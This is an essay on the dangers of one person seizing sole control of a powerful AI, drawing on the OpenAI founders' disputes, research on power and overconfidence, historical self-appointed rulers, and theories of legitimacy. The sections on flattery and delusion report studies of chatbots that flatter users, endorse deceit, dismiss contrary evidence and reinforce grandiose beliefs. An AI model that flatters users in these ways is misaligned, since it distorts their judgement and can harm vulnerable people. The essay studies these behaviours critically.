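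Altman has seen these quarrels more closely than almost anyone, but he isn't a neutral witness. In TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he says he is proud of having refused Musk unilateral control, which presents him as someone who turned down power. PC Gamer questions why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder in the technology if the goal is to democratise it. Sharing a technology also doesn't mean sharing control of it, since hundreds of millions of people can use ChatGPT while a handful decide what the next model will be like.

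Still, the comparison to the ring in Tolkien's novel is a good one. The wizard Gandalf refuses the ring because he knows he would take it out of pity, wanting the strength to do good, and that it would corrupt him through that wish. A greedy person may suspect her own motives, but the economist wants to save patients and has no obvious reason to distrust that desire.

The argument has two faults that are easy to miss if you believe it. If five people each believe that they are the only safe person to control an AI, at least four of them are wrong, yet the argument is equally convincing to all five. Even if the fifth is right, she may not be entitled to control it. The argument also compares a person only with her rivals and leaves out arrangements in which nobody has sole control, although Sutskever and Brockman pointed out to Musk that they could create one.

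### Power and overconfidence

People with power may become too sure of their own judgement. Nathanael Fast and colleagues tested this in five experiments, reported in *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (2012). In three, participants spent a few minutes recalling an episode that involved power. The fourth measured the power people had in their jobs, and the fifth assigned them to more or less powerful roles. People who felt powerful were more overconfident, and they lost money betting on how much they knew. The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful people feel incompetent in the area they had power over.

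If that last result is right, a powerful person who keeps encountering her own mistakes may stay fairly sensible. But the economist might not encounter many, because the AI does most of the work and its successes will feel like hers.

But recalling an episode for a few minutes is a poor substitute for years in charge of a health system. Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. Some related findings have failed to replicate. A 2010 experiment with 42 people reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" changed their hormones and made them take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it with 200 people in 2015, the participants said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and willingness to take risks didn't change. Fast and colleagues used different methods, so this doesn't refute their finding, but it is a reason not to put much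 weight on the size of the effect they found.

In a 2009 article in the journal *Brain*, David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that some leaders acquire a "hubris syndrome" in office. They list fourteen symptoms, including contempt for advice, a messianic way of talking about one's work, and a belief that one answers to history or God rather than to colleagues. To have the syndrome, a leader must show at least three symptoms, including at least one of the five that the article treats as unique to it. Owen and Davidson reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and judged that one president and four prime ministers had clearly developed it.

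Owen and Davidson think hubris syndrome is most likely in people who have great success, years in power and few constraints, and that it usually fades after they leave office. The economist could meet all three conditions. But the syndrome is not a recognised diagnosis, and the study is closer to biography than to an experiment, since Owen and Davidson judged the leaders from published accounts and knew whose career had ended badly. One of the four prime ministers was Margaret Thatcher, whom Owen had spent years opposing in Parliament.

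Overconfident people may also be better at getting power. Suppose one person in ten is badly overconfident, and such people are three times as likely as others to reach the top. Then a quarter of leaders will be badly overconfident even if power makes no one more confident. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assess people before and after they gained power, and compare them with similar people who never gained it.

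So the economist has some reason to expect that power will make her overconfident, but no reliable estimate of how much. Her minister has reason for concern even if power doesn't have that effect, because she may already have been overconfident when he hired her.

### Secrecy and special access

People often have good reasons to keep information about a powerful AI secret. If the health project published the AI's weaknesses, criminals could use them to attack hospitals. But when people lose access to this information, fewer are left who might notice a mistake.

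Suppose a plan contains a serious flaw that each reader has a 10% chance of spotting. If thirty people read the plan, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them spots the flaw. If the government restricts the plan to three people, the chance is 27%. If each of the three would keep quiet half the time for fear of annoying the economist, the chance that she hears about the flaw falls to 14%. With each change she hears fewer objections, and she can easily conclude that her plans are getting better.

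People do keep quiet about their doubts. Sutskever and Brockman began their email of 20 September by admitting that they had several important concerns they had never raised with Musk or Altman. They had been afraid of harming the relationship, losing the two men's respect, and losing them as partners. They said that Altman was a real counterbalance to Musk and that they were much worse at being one. They also thought the negotiation might turn out to be the highest-stakes conversation the world had seen. If two co-founders kept quiet in those circumstances, a junior analyst in the economist's office may well do the same. And if the project is secret, she can't take her doubts to a friend outside it.

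Special access can also change what an insider thinks of everyone else. In his memoir *Secrets*, Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, describes a warning he gave Henry Kissinger in 1968, when Kissinger was about to enter the White House. Ellsberg told him that secret information would first exhilarate him, then make him feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without it. Soon he would think everyone without access was a fool. When outside experts spoke, Kissinger would wonder what they would say if they knew what he knew, and he would stop learning from them.

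This is one man's observation, not a measurement, but it fits the economist's situation closely. When a doctor at a distant hospital complains that the AI's schedules are dangerous, she is drawing on what she has seen on the ward. But the economist will know things about the AI that she doesn't, and might naturally assume that she would agree if she had seen the test reports.

### Flattery by the AI

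Most collaborators will now work with an AI that is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter users or agree with them beyond what the facts support. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven leading models for sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). When people asked for advice about something they had done, the models endorsed their behaviour 50% more often than humans did, even when the question mentioned deceit or manipulation.

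Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. After talking to a sycophantic version, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more. Developers train models partly on such ratings, so they may unintentionally reward flattery.

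Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar with political opinions, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the one that disagreed with them highly biased.

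This is the best evidence for any of the four influences, because the researchers decided at random who got the flattery. But the conversations were brief, and none of the participants was in charge of anything. The experiments don't show that the effects last, or that they accumulate over two years of daily use.

An AI's repeated praise might convince a collaborator that she alone should steer it. Suppose an economist starts out 50% sure that she is the best person to run a project, and believes the AI is twice as likely to praise each of her decisions if she is. After it praises five of them, the odds rise to 32 to 1, and she should be about 97% sure. But if the AI would have praised anybody's decisions, its praise is not evidence, and she should still be at 50%, even though she did the arithmetic correctly. Simulations by Kartik Chandra and colleagues suggest that a sycophantic chatbot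 can lead even a perfectly rational user into a false belief. Knowing that the AI flatters people would only partly protect her, because she would also need to know how much it flatters them.

### People who lost touch with reality

In rare cases, chatbot users have come to believe extraordinary things about themselves. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues reviewed 17 cases from press reports in 2025. Some people believed they had a messianic mission or had discovered a hidden truth about reality. Others believed the chatbot was conscious or divine, or that it loved them. Because journalists choose striking cases, the review shows that such beliefs occur but not how often.

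The most detailed evidence comes from users' conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One of the 19 died by suicide. Because there were too many messages to label by hand, the researchers used another AI to label them and compared a sample of its labels with their own.

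The paper gives two figures for sycophancy, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages in one place and more than 70% in another. Both sound worse than they are, because they count messages that merely summarise what the user has just said. Open praise or encouragement appeared in 65% of messages.

Their figure for grand significance is more relevant to someone who might want to steer an AI. It covers messages that treat the user or the user's ideas as having historic, cosmic or spiritual importance. The labelling AI found this in 37.5% of the chatbots' messages, but when human reviewers checked 13 messages it had flagged, a majority agreed with it on only 4. If that rate held for all the flagged messages, the true figure would be nearer 12%, though the sample is so small that it could easily be half or double that. The three reviewers also disagreed with each other, and they didn't all see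 grand significance in any of the 20 messages they checked for this label. So the chatbots probably did tell these users fairly often that they were important to history, but 37.5% is too precise and probably too high.

One chatbot user believed they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot made comparisons with Einstein. Another decided to notify space agencies about a method of seeing into the future. A third showed the chatbot articles and acquaintances' opinions as evidence against its claims to be conscious. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others had worked hard to suppress. The user had sensibly asked other people, but the chatbot presented those people's doubts as part of the effort to suppress the discovery.

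The user who most resembled a self-appointed guide began with conversations about a hallucinogenic drug, misdiagnosed mental illness, and new discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from different religions. Even this user, as far as the summary shows, did not try to take control of an AI on society's behalf.

Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to continue longer after messages about grand significance. People may stay because a chatbot tells them that they matter, or people who are already absorbed may both stay longer and attract such messages. The study can't show which explanation is right.

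The 19 users were not typical. Many came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. They had no comparison group of ordinary users. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, accounted for 81% of the messages where the researchers knew the model, although GPT-5 also flattered users in these logs. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but that figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused those signs.

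These cases are also a poor guide to the quarrels at OpenAI. Nothing in the founders' emails suggests that any of them was deluded, which in psychiatry means holding a fixed belief that doesn't change when the evidence goes against it. Many sane and well-informed people think that advanced AI will decide a great deal, and someone can be badly wrong about being indispensable without being ill. The economist is much more likely to become slightly overconfident, like the participants in the experiments, than to end up like the prophet. But even slight overconfidence might matter when she controls the AI.

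### From partner to sole controller

This scenario is conjecture, but each step is small enough to be believable. In the first year, the economist shares her authority with a review committee, which examines 200 of the AI's proposals and blocks 20. Twelve of those would have saved five lives each, and the other eight would have killed twenty people each, so the committee's decisions led to 60 deaths and prevented 160. But the economist can look up patients who died waiting for the twelve good proposals, while nobody knows who would have died from the eight bad ones.

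When the collaborator asks the AI whether the committee is causing deaths, it agrees, but it might also have agreed if she had asked whether the committee was saving lives.

In the second year, after somebody tries to break into the system, the security service restricts the test reports to three people, two of whom work for the collaborator. The committee now has to judge proposals without that evidence, so its questions become less useful, and she finds the meetings harder to sit through. She is right to think that its members understand less than she does.

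Then the ambulance crews go on strike, and the government lets her approve the AI's plans alone for three months. It goes well. She asks for another three months and gets them, and after that everyone forgets that her permission needs renewing. She works later than anyone and takes no extra pay, which she sees as proof that she isn't doing it for herself.

Finally, a new minister wants to appoint a second person with the power to stop the AI, and he suggests her old rival. She still thinks the project would carry a 4% risk of catastrophe under the rival and 1% under her. She has known for years that he is careless, and the AI shares her concern when she describes him. So she refuses to give him the access codes and tells the minister, sincerely, that she will hand over control as soon as she finds someone she can trust with it. Musk may well have been sincere too when he said that his control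 of OpenAI would only be initial.

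## What happened when people appointed themselves guides of society?

By keeping the access codes, the economist has become a self-appointed guide, a person who takes charge of a society's direction without the authority of its members. The government once let her approve plans alone, but that permission expired long ago. She means to use her power well, as did many people who took far more, including Oliver Cromwell, Maximilien Robespierre, Lenin, and the British officials who ruled India. We can ask what good each intended, why they thought they could act without consent, which checks they removed, and what happened next.

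### Cromwell expels Parliament

By 1651 Cromwell's army had won England's civil wars, and the victors had executed the king. What was left of Parliament governed the country, and people called it the Rump because the army had already thrown out many of its members. Cromwell expected it to pass religious and legal reforms, but it disappointed him. According to UK Parliament's *Rump dissolved*, he led an armed force into the Commons on 20 April 1653 and told the members that they had sat too long for any good they had been doing lately.

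Cromwell and his officers defended their expulsion of Parliament in the *Declaration by the Lord General and the Council on the dissolution* (1653). They wanted impartial justice and a proper settlement of civil and religious liberty. They had petitioned Parliament the previous August, with little result. The day before the expulsion, they asked about twenty members to hold back a bill on elections, which they believed would keep the same people in power, but Parliament hurried it forward the next morning. The officers said that "necessity and Providence" had led them further than they wished to go.

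Cromwell's appeal to providence made it hard for him to discover that he was wrong. If God shows his approval through events, every victory confirms the winner's judgement. The facts about the bill might have embarrassed him, but no copy survives, so historians still can't tell whether Parliament was trying to perpetuate itself.

In 1653 the officers planned to give power "for a time" to godly men of proven integrity, until the people had learned to value elected parliaments. They also hoped that the people "might forget Monarchy". In July Cromwell handed his authority to an assembly of 144 members whom he and the officers had chosen. In December its more moderate members handed that authority back to him, and he became Lord Protector. A written constitution obliged him to call parliaments, but he dissolved one in 1655 and another in 1658. He died that September. An annotation at Pepys' Diary,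 a website about the diarist Samuel Pepys, recounts how the army deposed his son Richard the following spring and invited back the members whom Cromwell had expelled. Forty-two came, and in October the army shut them out again. The monarchy returned in 1660.

Cromwell seems to have been sincere about handing over power, since he did it once. But he handed it to people he had picked, and everyone had seen that an assembly would last only as long as the army tolerated it.

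### Robespierre's virtue and terror

Robespierre had a better claim to authority. French voters elected the National Convention in 1792, and the Convention chose the Committee of Public Safety, the twelve men who ran the country during war and revolt. Robespierre was their leading figure. But voters also approved a new constitution in 1793, and the Convention suspended it until peace came.

In his speech *On Political Morality* of 5 February 1794, Robespierre set out the committee's aims. He wanted the "peaceful enjoyment of liberty and equality" in a republic where officials answered to the people and the people to justice. In peacetime such a republic would depend on virtue, by which he meant love of the nation and its laws. During a revolution it also needed terror, without which "virtue is impotent". He called the revolutionary government "the despotism of liberty against tyranny", and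 said that constitutional rule would follow once the war against tyranny was won.

By then the government had suppressed most of the revolts and the danger of invasion had receded. Robespierre now warned of secret enemies who, he said, would go on conspiring until crime had lost all hope. Because these enemies were secret, nobody could show that the emergency was over. He also said that only republicans were citizens of the Republic, and he compared people who pleaded for the accused to people who shielded the enemy from French bayonets. An official who thought an arrest was a mistake therefore had good reason to say nothing. In June a new law took away defendants' lawyers and left juries to choose between acquittal and death.

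An editor's introduction to another version of the speech, *Speech of February 5, 1794*, credits the committee's policies with bringing stability to France and victory to its armies. But executions in Paris became more frequent that summer, while the armies were winning, so military danger can't explain them all. Courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death during the Terror. Members of the Convention had left themselves no gentler way to correct Robespierre, and many feared they would be executed next. At the end of July they had him arrested and sent him to the guillotine the following day.

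### Lenin closes an elected assembly

Lenin wanted to end exploitation. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) he argued that workers left to themselves would fight for better wages but would not arrive at revolutionary socialism, so a disciplined party of professional revolutionaries, the vanguard, had to lead them there. Leon Trotsky, then his opponent, warned in 1904 that the party's organisation would replace the party, the central committee would replace the organisation, and finally a dictator would replace the committee.

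Lenin's party, the Bolsheviks, seized power in October 1917 in the name of the soviets, which were councils of workers, soldiers and peasants. They allowed an election for a Constituent Assembly to go ahead in November and won about a quarter of the vote. The Socialist Revolutionaries, who had more support among peasants, came first. The assembly met for about thirteen hours in January 1918. The Bolsheviks walked out when it refused to recognise soviet power, and Lenin's government closed it.

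Lenin (1918) argues in the draft of the decree that the parties had drawn up their lists of candidates before the October Revolution. The Socialist Revolutionaries had since split, so their voters could not choose between the wing that supported the Bolsheviks and the wing that opposed them. A Marxist defence of the closure, republished by Workers' Liberty, makes the same complaint and adds that Marxists have never been "worshippers of formal democracy".

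The complaint about the lists was fair, but the obvious remedy was another election with new lists, as the Marxist Rosa Luxemburg pointed out later that year from a German prison. Lenin didn't propose one in his draft. He claimed that the working classes had learned from experience that parliaments were incompatible with socialism. Anyone who accepts this can only interpret a vote against the Bolsheviks as a sign that the voters have more to learn.

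The soviets' Central Executive Committee adopted the decree with two votes against and five abstentions. Part of the hall greeted Lenin with cries of "Dictator", according to *Newspapers on the Constituent Assembly* (1918). Over the next few years the Bolsheviks suppressed the other parties, including the left-wing Socialist Revolutionaries who had helped them close the assembly, and in 1921 they banned factions within their own party. By the late 1930s Stalin could have almost any of Lenin's old colleagues shot. Russia had no other freely contested national election for about seventy years. By closing the assembly, Lenin removed the people best placed to stop his successor. Still, the assembly might not have produced a stable democracy, because a civil war was starting and it had armed opponents on several sides.

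### Mill defends British rule in India

John Stuart Mill opposed this kind of politics in Europe and blamed the worst of the French Revolution on "a usurping few". Yet he worked for 35 years for the East India Company, a trading company that had come to govern much of India, and he defended rule by a few there.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues against compelling people for their own good, but he makes an exception for peoples he calls barbarians. He considers despotism over them legitimate if it aims to improve them and succeeds. The exception ends once they can improve through free and equal discussion. In *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, Chiu and Taylor reconstruct the stages Mill had in mind. The despot first teaches obedience and steady work, then replaces his own will with general laws. He gives peasants secure rights to their land, so that they have a reason to plan and save. Finally,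 he calls representatives to advise him, which prepares them to govern without him.

Chiu and Taylor think critics are wrong to treat Mill as a crude apologist for empire. They also think his theory is weak because he barely explains why a despot would work towards his own removal. Mill suggests that a king struggling against local lords may have to give his subjects more power in order to win. For India, he relied mostly on the conscience and ability of British officials.

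Mill had good evidence against relying on either. In Bengal, officials who wanted to protect the peasants mistook a class of hereditary rent collectors for English-style landowners and gave them the land, which they did nothing to improve. Mill blamed the mistake on the difficulty ordinary minds have in imagining a society unlike their own. Elsewhere, the British protected Indian princes against rebellion and so removed the main restraint on them. Mill held England morally accountable for half a century of the tyranny and anarchy that resulted.

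Mill (1862) writes in *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State* that "responsibility to the governed is the greatest of all securities for good government". That principle condemns the way India was governed, since Indians had no vote. Mill wanted the British Parliament to keep only a right to inspect and veto, because its members knew little about India and listened too readily to English settlers. He may have been right about Parliament, but his solution left Indians with hardly any protection except the good character of their rulers.

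Britain left India in 1947 after decades of Indian campaigning and a world war that had exhausted it, not because its officials had judged India ready for self-rule. Millions of Indians died in famines under British rule, the last of which struck Bengal in 1943. Defenders of the empire mention the railways and the courts, but nobody knows what a self-governing India would have built in the same period.

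### Solon and Washington

By the early sixth century BC, many poor Athenians had lost their land or their freedom to the rich, and the two sides were close to war. Aristotle says in *The Athenian Constitution* that both sides agreed to make Solon mediator and entrust the whole constitution to him. He cancelled debts, banned loans secured on the borrower's own person, and wrote new laws. He could have made himself tyrant, which to Greeks meant a sole ruler who had taken power outside the law.

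According to Plutarch's *Life of Solon*, Solon's friends wanted him to become tyrant of Athens. They said that a good man's virtues would make a tyranny lawful as soon as he seized it, and they cited the island of Euboea and the city of Mytilene as places where they thought this had happened. Solon replied that tyranny was a lovely place but there was no way down from it. He had the chief officials swear to keep his laws, then left for Egypt and said he would be away for ten years. He left partly because people kept asking him to explain or change the laws, and he thought they should follow them as written.

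In the spring of 1783, with the fighting over but no peace treaty signed, some of George Washington's army officers talked of defying Congress, which had failed to pay them. Washington talked them out of it and kept his command until the peace was official. That December he appeared before Congress to "surrender into their hands the trust committed to me", in the words of his *Resignation Address*. The president of Congress replied by praising him for always having respected "the rights of the civil power". McDonald's *Cincinnatus Reborn* repeats a story that George III called him "the most distinguished of any man living" for giving up his power. Hillman's *Resignation of Military Commission* adds that he returned as president in 1789 and again left voluntarily after two terms. Although he gave up public power, he continued to own slaves.

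Solon and Washington had good characters by the standards of their time, but they could also give up power more easily than Cromwell or Robespierre. Other people had given them a definite task, and they could tell when they had finished it. Officials could apply Solon's laws without him, and Washington could resign to the same Congress that had appointed him. Neither had to fear prison or execution as a private citizen. Cromwell could not return his power to Parliament because he had expelled it, and Robespierre could hardly have retired safely after sending so many people's friends to the guillotine.

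Washington also gave up his power without waiting for a successor he trusted. He returned it to a weak assembly that couldn't pay its own soldiers, though he had good reason to think he was more capable than most of its members. The economist says she will hand over control when she finds the right person, but if Washington had set that condition, he might have stayed in command for life.

Giving up power doesn't guarantee a good result. Athens had four years of peace after Solon, but in the fifth its factions couldn't agree on a chief official. A later chief official refused to leave office until the Athenians forced him out. When Solon was old, a popular leader called Peisistratus asked for a bodyguard of fifty men with clubs. Solon spoke against it, Plutarch writes, but the people voted for it, and Peisistratus used his guards to become tyrant.

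### How often does it end badly?

People remember Robespierre and Lenin because so many died, so a list that begins with them is poor evidence of how often self-appointed guides do harm. A fair count would include every ruler who seized power and then governed competently, many of whom are now obscure. Ancient writers say that Peisistratus, for example, ruled rather well. Mill thought that Akbar and Charlemagne had improved their peoples. Solon's friends cited Pittacus of Mytilene, whose city gave him absolute power during a civil conflict. He is said to have given it up after ten years.

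Unchecked rulers can make large changes quickly, whether good or harmful. Modern dictatorships have produced some of the fastest economic growth on record and some of the worst disasters, occasionally in the same country. The Chinese Communist Party presided over a famine that killed tens of millions of people around 1960. After 1978 the same party, still without elections, oversaw an enormous rise in living standards.

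The range of results matters to the economist as much as the success rate. Suppose nine out of ten people in her position each save 20,000 lives, and the tenth causes the catastrophe that kills a million. Nine of them would be right to think they were doing good, but the ten together would cause a net loss of 820,000 lives.

Good rulers also die or change. Mill wrote that when a despot comes from the country's own people, a good one is "a rare and transitory accident." Peisistratus left Athens to his sons, one of whom became a harsh tyrant. If each new sole ruler has even a 50% chance of being good, the chance of three good ones in a row is one in eight. The economist may be careful with the access codes, but someone else will have them after her.

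### How far the comparison holds

The economist clearly does not resemble Robespierre. She has no soldiers, she runs hospitals, and she has power mainly because people forgot to take it back. She is more like the East India Company in one respect, because both acquired the powers of a government in stages while most people thought of them as something else.

The way these people postponed consent does carry over. Cromwell's officers would hold elections once the people understood their true interest, and Robespierre would restore the constitution once the Republic's enemies were beaten. Lenin thought that workers needed leadership until they understood socialism, and Mill thought that Indians needed despotism until they could profit from free discussion. In each case the rulers decided whether the condition had been met, and they would lose power if they decided it had. The economist's condition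 is that she must find someone she can trust, and she too is the only judge of whether she has met it.

The self-appointed guides' certainty and the emergencies they faced made the delay look reasonable. They were all sure of their purpose, so they took opposition as a sign of corruption, treachery or ignorance. Most also faced a real danger at the start. The ambulance strike was a real danger too, but she kept the powers it gave her after it ended. By then, the people who might have told her she was wrong had left, lost access to the test reports, or stopped trying. Having an AI doesn't change any of this, and an AI that agrees with her makes it worse.

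The comparison is weakest when it comes to helpers. Cromwell's officers ended their declaration by ordering judges, sheriffs, mayors and other officials to keep working, because the army couldn't govern England without them. Mill wrote that in India everything depended on "the personal qualities and capacities of the agents of government". Helpers can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell somebody about it. Arendt thought leaders would be helpless if enough people withdrew their support, and Robespierre fell within two days of losing political support.

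An AI that writes the plans, sends out the instructions and answers the complaints could replace many of these people. The economist still needs nurses and ambulance drivers, but she may no longer need the cooperation of hundreds of administrators. A future guide could keep governing after losing nearly everyone's support, unless the AI refuses to help someone seize power. The historical cases probably understate this danger.

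In another respect, these cases may overstate the danger. Rulers have had clever advisers, as Dionysius had Plato, but none had an adviser who was better than he was at almost every part of his job. A sufficiently capable and honest AI might have warned the officials in Bengal that rent collectors were not landowners. It might also tell the economist that the review committee was saving lives, if she asked a neutral question and wanted to know the answer.

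The economist would still have to decide when to believe the AI. Mill noticed that foreign rulers get most of their detailed knowledge from local people, find it hard to know whom to trust, and tend to settle on the most submissive. The economist likewise depends on the AI for nearly everything she knows about the health system. If it is more capable than she is, she can't check most of its reasoning, and its agreeable manner is no evidence that it is right.

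## If one person really were the best judge, would that entitle them to steer?

The economist refuses to give her old rival the access codes because she thinks the risk of catastrophe would be 4% under him and 1% under her. Suppose she is right, and that independent testers confirm both figures and agree that nobody in the country understands the AI as well as she does. If the rival is the only alternative, she saves an expected 30,000 lives by keeping sole control. She is clearly good at exercising power, but she may still lack legitimacy, which is the moral right to exercise it over other people.

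### Philosopher-kings

In *The Republic*, Plato says that cities "will never have rest from their evils" until philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers. He compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. They call the one man who has studied the stars a useless stargazer. Few of us would want to sail on that ship or have a vote decide how to remove a tumour.

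Plato's philosophers differ from the economist, however. The city picks them when they are young, then trains and tests them until they are fifty. They own no private property, they would rather be doing philosophy, and they take turns at ruling. The economist may be just as unselfish, but nobody chose her to rule indefinitely and she won't let anyone else take a turn.

The ship comparison also leaves out the fact that the passengers choose the port, even though the navigator knows how to reach it. The economist may know better than anyone how likely the AI is to fail without knowing how much danger patients should accept for shorter waiting lists. Plato would answer that philosophers understand what is good as well as how to achieve it, and for the sake of argument we can suppose that she does too.

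Aristotle thought that even the wisest person usually decides better in company. Suppose the economist spots 80% of the AI's dangerous proposals, a less able colleague spots 60%, and their misses are independent. Together they will spot 92%. Aristotle made an exception for someone so superior that other people would only get in the way. But Estlund points out in *Why Not Epistocracy?* that Aristotle's argument for deciding in company doesn't show that the colleague should have a vote. The economist could listen to everybody and then decide alone.

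### What makes you boss?

In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), the political philosopher David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this entitles them to rule.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to rule. We do as a doctor says because of her expertise, but he thinks her right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so he looks for another source of authority. He thinks rulers must be able to justify their power in terms acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He doesn't count crazy or vicious objections, such as those of a racist who thinks his own race should rule, but a point of view can be mistaken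 and still count. Even if the pope really knew God's will, an atheist could reasonably doubt it, so nobody could use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing him.

In the health adviser case, a nurse who has seen one of the AI's schedules go badly wrong may doubt that the economist is the best judge. We have assumed that she is mistaken, but she is neither crazy nor vicious. On Estlund's view, the economist therefore can't base her authority on a claim that the nurse has good reason to question.

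The economist Bryan Caplan objects that majorities also tell people what to do. In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), he asks whether it isn't more arrogant to boss people around when you don't know better than when you do. Estlund answers in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that he never meant to rule out legitimate bosses, and that "What makes you boss?" is a real question that sometimes has a good answer.

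Estlund's own answer starts from juries. If a jury convicts a man after a proper trial, his jailer must not release him just because the jailer privately thinks he is innocent. Within limits, the verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because it comes from a procedure that tends to reach the truth and that all qualified points of view can accept. Fairness alone wouldn't be enough, since a coin toss is also fair. Estlund thinks democracy has authority for similar reasons. It needs to do better than chance, and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view can accept, but it doesn't have to do better than the wisest citizen.

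On this account, the economist had authority during the ambulance strike and lost it when her permission ran out, even if her judgement had improved by then. Similarly, a juror who is sure that the other eleven are wrong may keep arguing with them, but he may not enforce his own verdict.

Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, which would be a milder form of rule by the wise. Estlund accepts that education helps people govern well, but says the educated may share biases that cancel the benefit. This could easily be true of AI experts. The people who know most about a powerful AI are usually those who chose to work with it, and many of them own shares in the company that makes it.

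Mulligan argues that Estlund's test would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that the test doesn't block every argument for giving experts more power. Estlund leaves it largely open which objections count, though the test's results depend heavily on that.

*Authority and Expertise* avoids this difficulty by arguing that an expert's instructions help me only if recognising the expert is easier than judging the matter myself. In politics it often isn't easier, or different citizens have reason to trust different experts, so no expert has authority over everyone. In our example, testers vouch for the economist, but a real minister would have to take her word for it, because the economist controls who sees the test reports.

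The 30,000 lives still give the economist a strong reason to oppose the rival's appointment and to tell the minister and the public what she knows about him. But the minister could appoint somebody else, or let the rival stop the AI without letting him run it.

### The kind master

Even if the economist used her power so well that nobody had anything to complain about, Philip Pettit would still object. He belongs to the republican tradition in political thought, which goes back to ancient Rome. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices more or less as they please, whether or not they ever do. His example is an employer who could fire you for your political opinions but lets you say what you like at election time. Pettit says you have latitude but not liberty, because you speak with the employer's permission.

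Pettit told Persuasion that the Romans' favourite illustration was a slave with a kindly master. Even if the master never gives him an order, the slave isn't free, because he depends on his master's continuing goodwill. In Prospect's *Just freedom*, Pettit says the same of anyone who lives in another person's power, "even if that other person is really nice to you".

Through the AI, the economist can close a ward, transfer a surgeon to the other end of the country or delay a critic's operation. She would never do these things out of spite, but a surgeon who wants to publish a complaint about the AI still has to consider how the economist will react. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people should be able to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The surgeon can't do this with the economist, however gentle she is.

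He doesn't demand perfect protection. Laws, social norms and the fear of disgrace may be enough to restrain a powerful person. If a court could reverse the economist's decisions and the minister could actually dismiss her, the surgeon would have much less to fear, even if the economist still ran the project.

Pettit contrasts his view with that of Niko Kolodny, who thinks the greater evil is standing below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit explains it, this inferiority must be registered by the people involved. The stronger person must exercise the power or welcome having it, or the weaker one must submit. If nobody outside the ministry knew that the economist controlled the AI, her patients might not be her inferiors in Kolodny's sense, but she would still dominate them in Pettit's. Pettit's account seems more useful here, because people can control an AI in secret.

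Some critics say that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet, since any large enough group of your fellow citizens could gang up on you. Such a group could, but thousands of people would have to agree to do it and you would probably hear about it, whereas the economist only has to change her mind.

It is harder to say how bad domination is. A man waiting for a heart operation might prefer a kind master and a good surgeon to political freedom and a worse surgeon, and we can't work out from Pettit's definition how many lives freedom is worth. But the economist's skill as a judge doesn't reduce the domination, and if anything it makes people less likely to insist on a check on the economist's power.

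### The unilateralist's curse

We have granted that the economist is the best judge. In real life she would have to decide this for herself, and the people who decide to act alone are not a random sample. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any one member of a group can do something that affects everybody. Suppose ten people could each release a new AI system. Releasing it would be harmful, but each of them has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that none of them makes the mistake is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that somebody releases it. In general, if N people each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts is

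1 − (1 − p)^N.

With twenty people it rises to 88%. Nobody in the example is selfish or biased towards acting. They make different mistakes, and the person who most overestimates the benefits is the one who acts. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the object is worth. The same selection occurs when only people who underestimate a project's risk apply to run it.

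One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a rich Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and might provide some hunting. Plenty of other people could have brought in rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person to do it. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also affects vetoes. If ten people must all agree to a good plan, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a bad one, there is a 65% chance that somebody blocks it. The economist faces both problems, because she can approve the AI's plans when everyone else would refuse, and by keeping the codes she can block a safeguard that everyone else wants.

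As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. When any of several well-meaning people could act or block alone, each should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias. One way they suggest to follow the principle is for the group to share its evidence and talk. If that is impossible or doesn't produce agreement, each person can adjust her own estimate by asking how good the plan would probably be if she were the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of their model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead if the plan looks even slightly good. If four people could each act, she should wait until her estimate of the plan's value is above zero by one standard deviation of the estimate's error.

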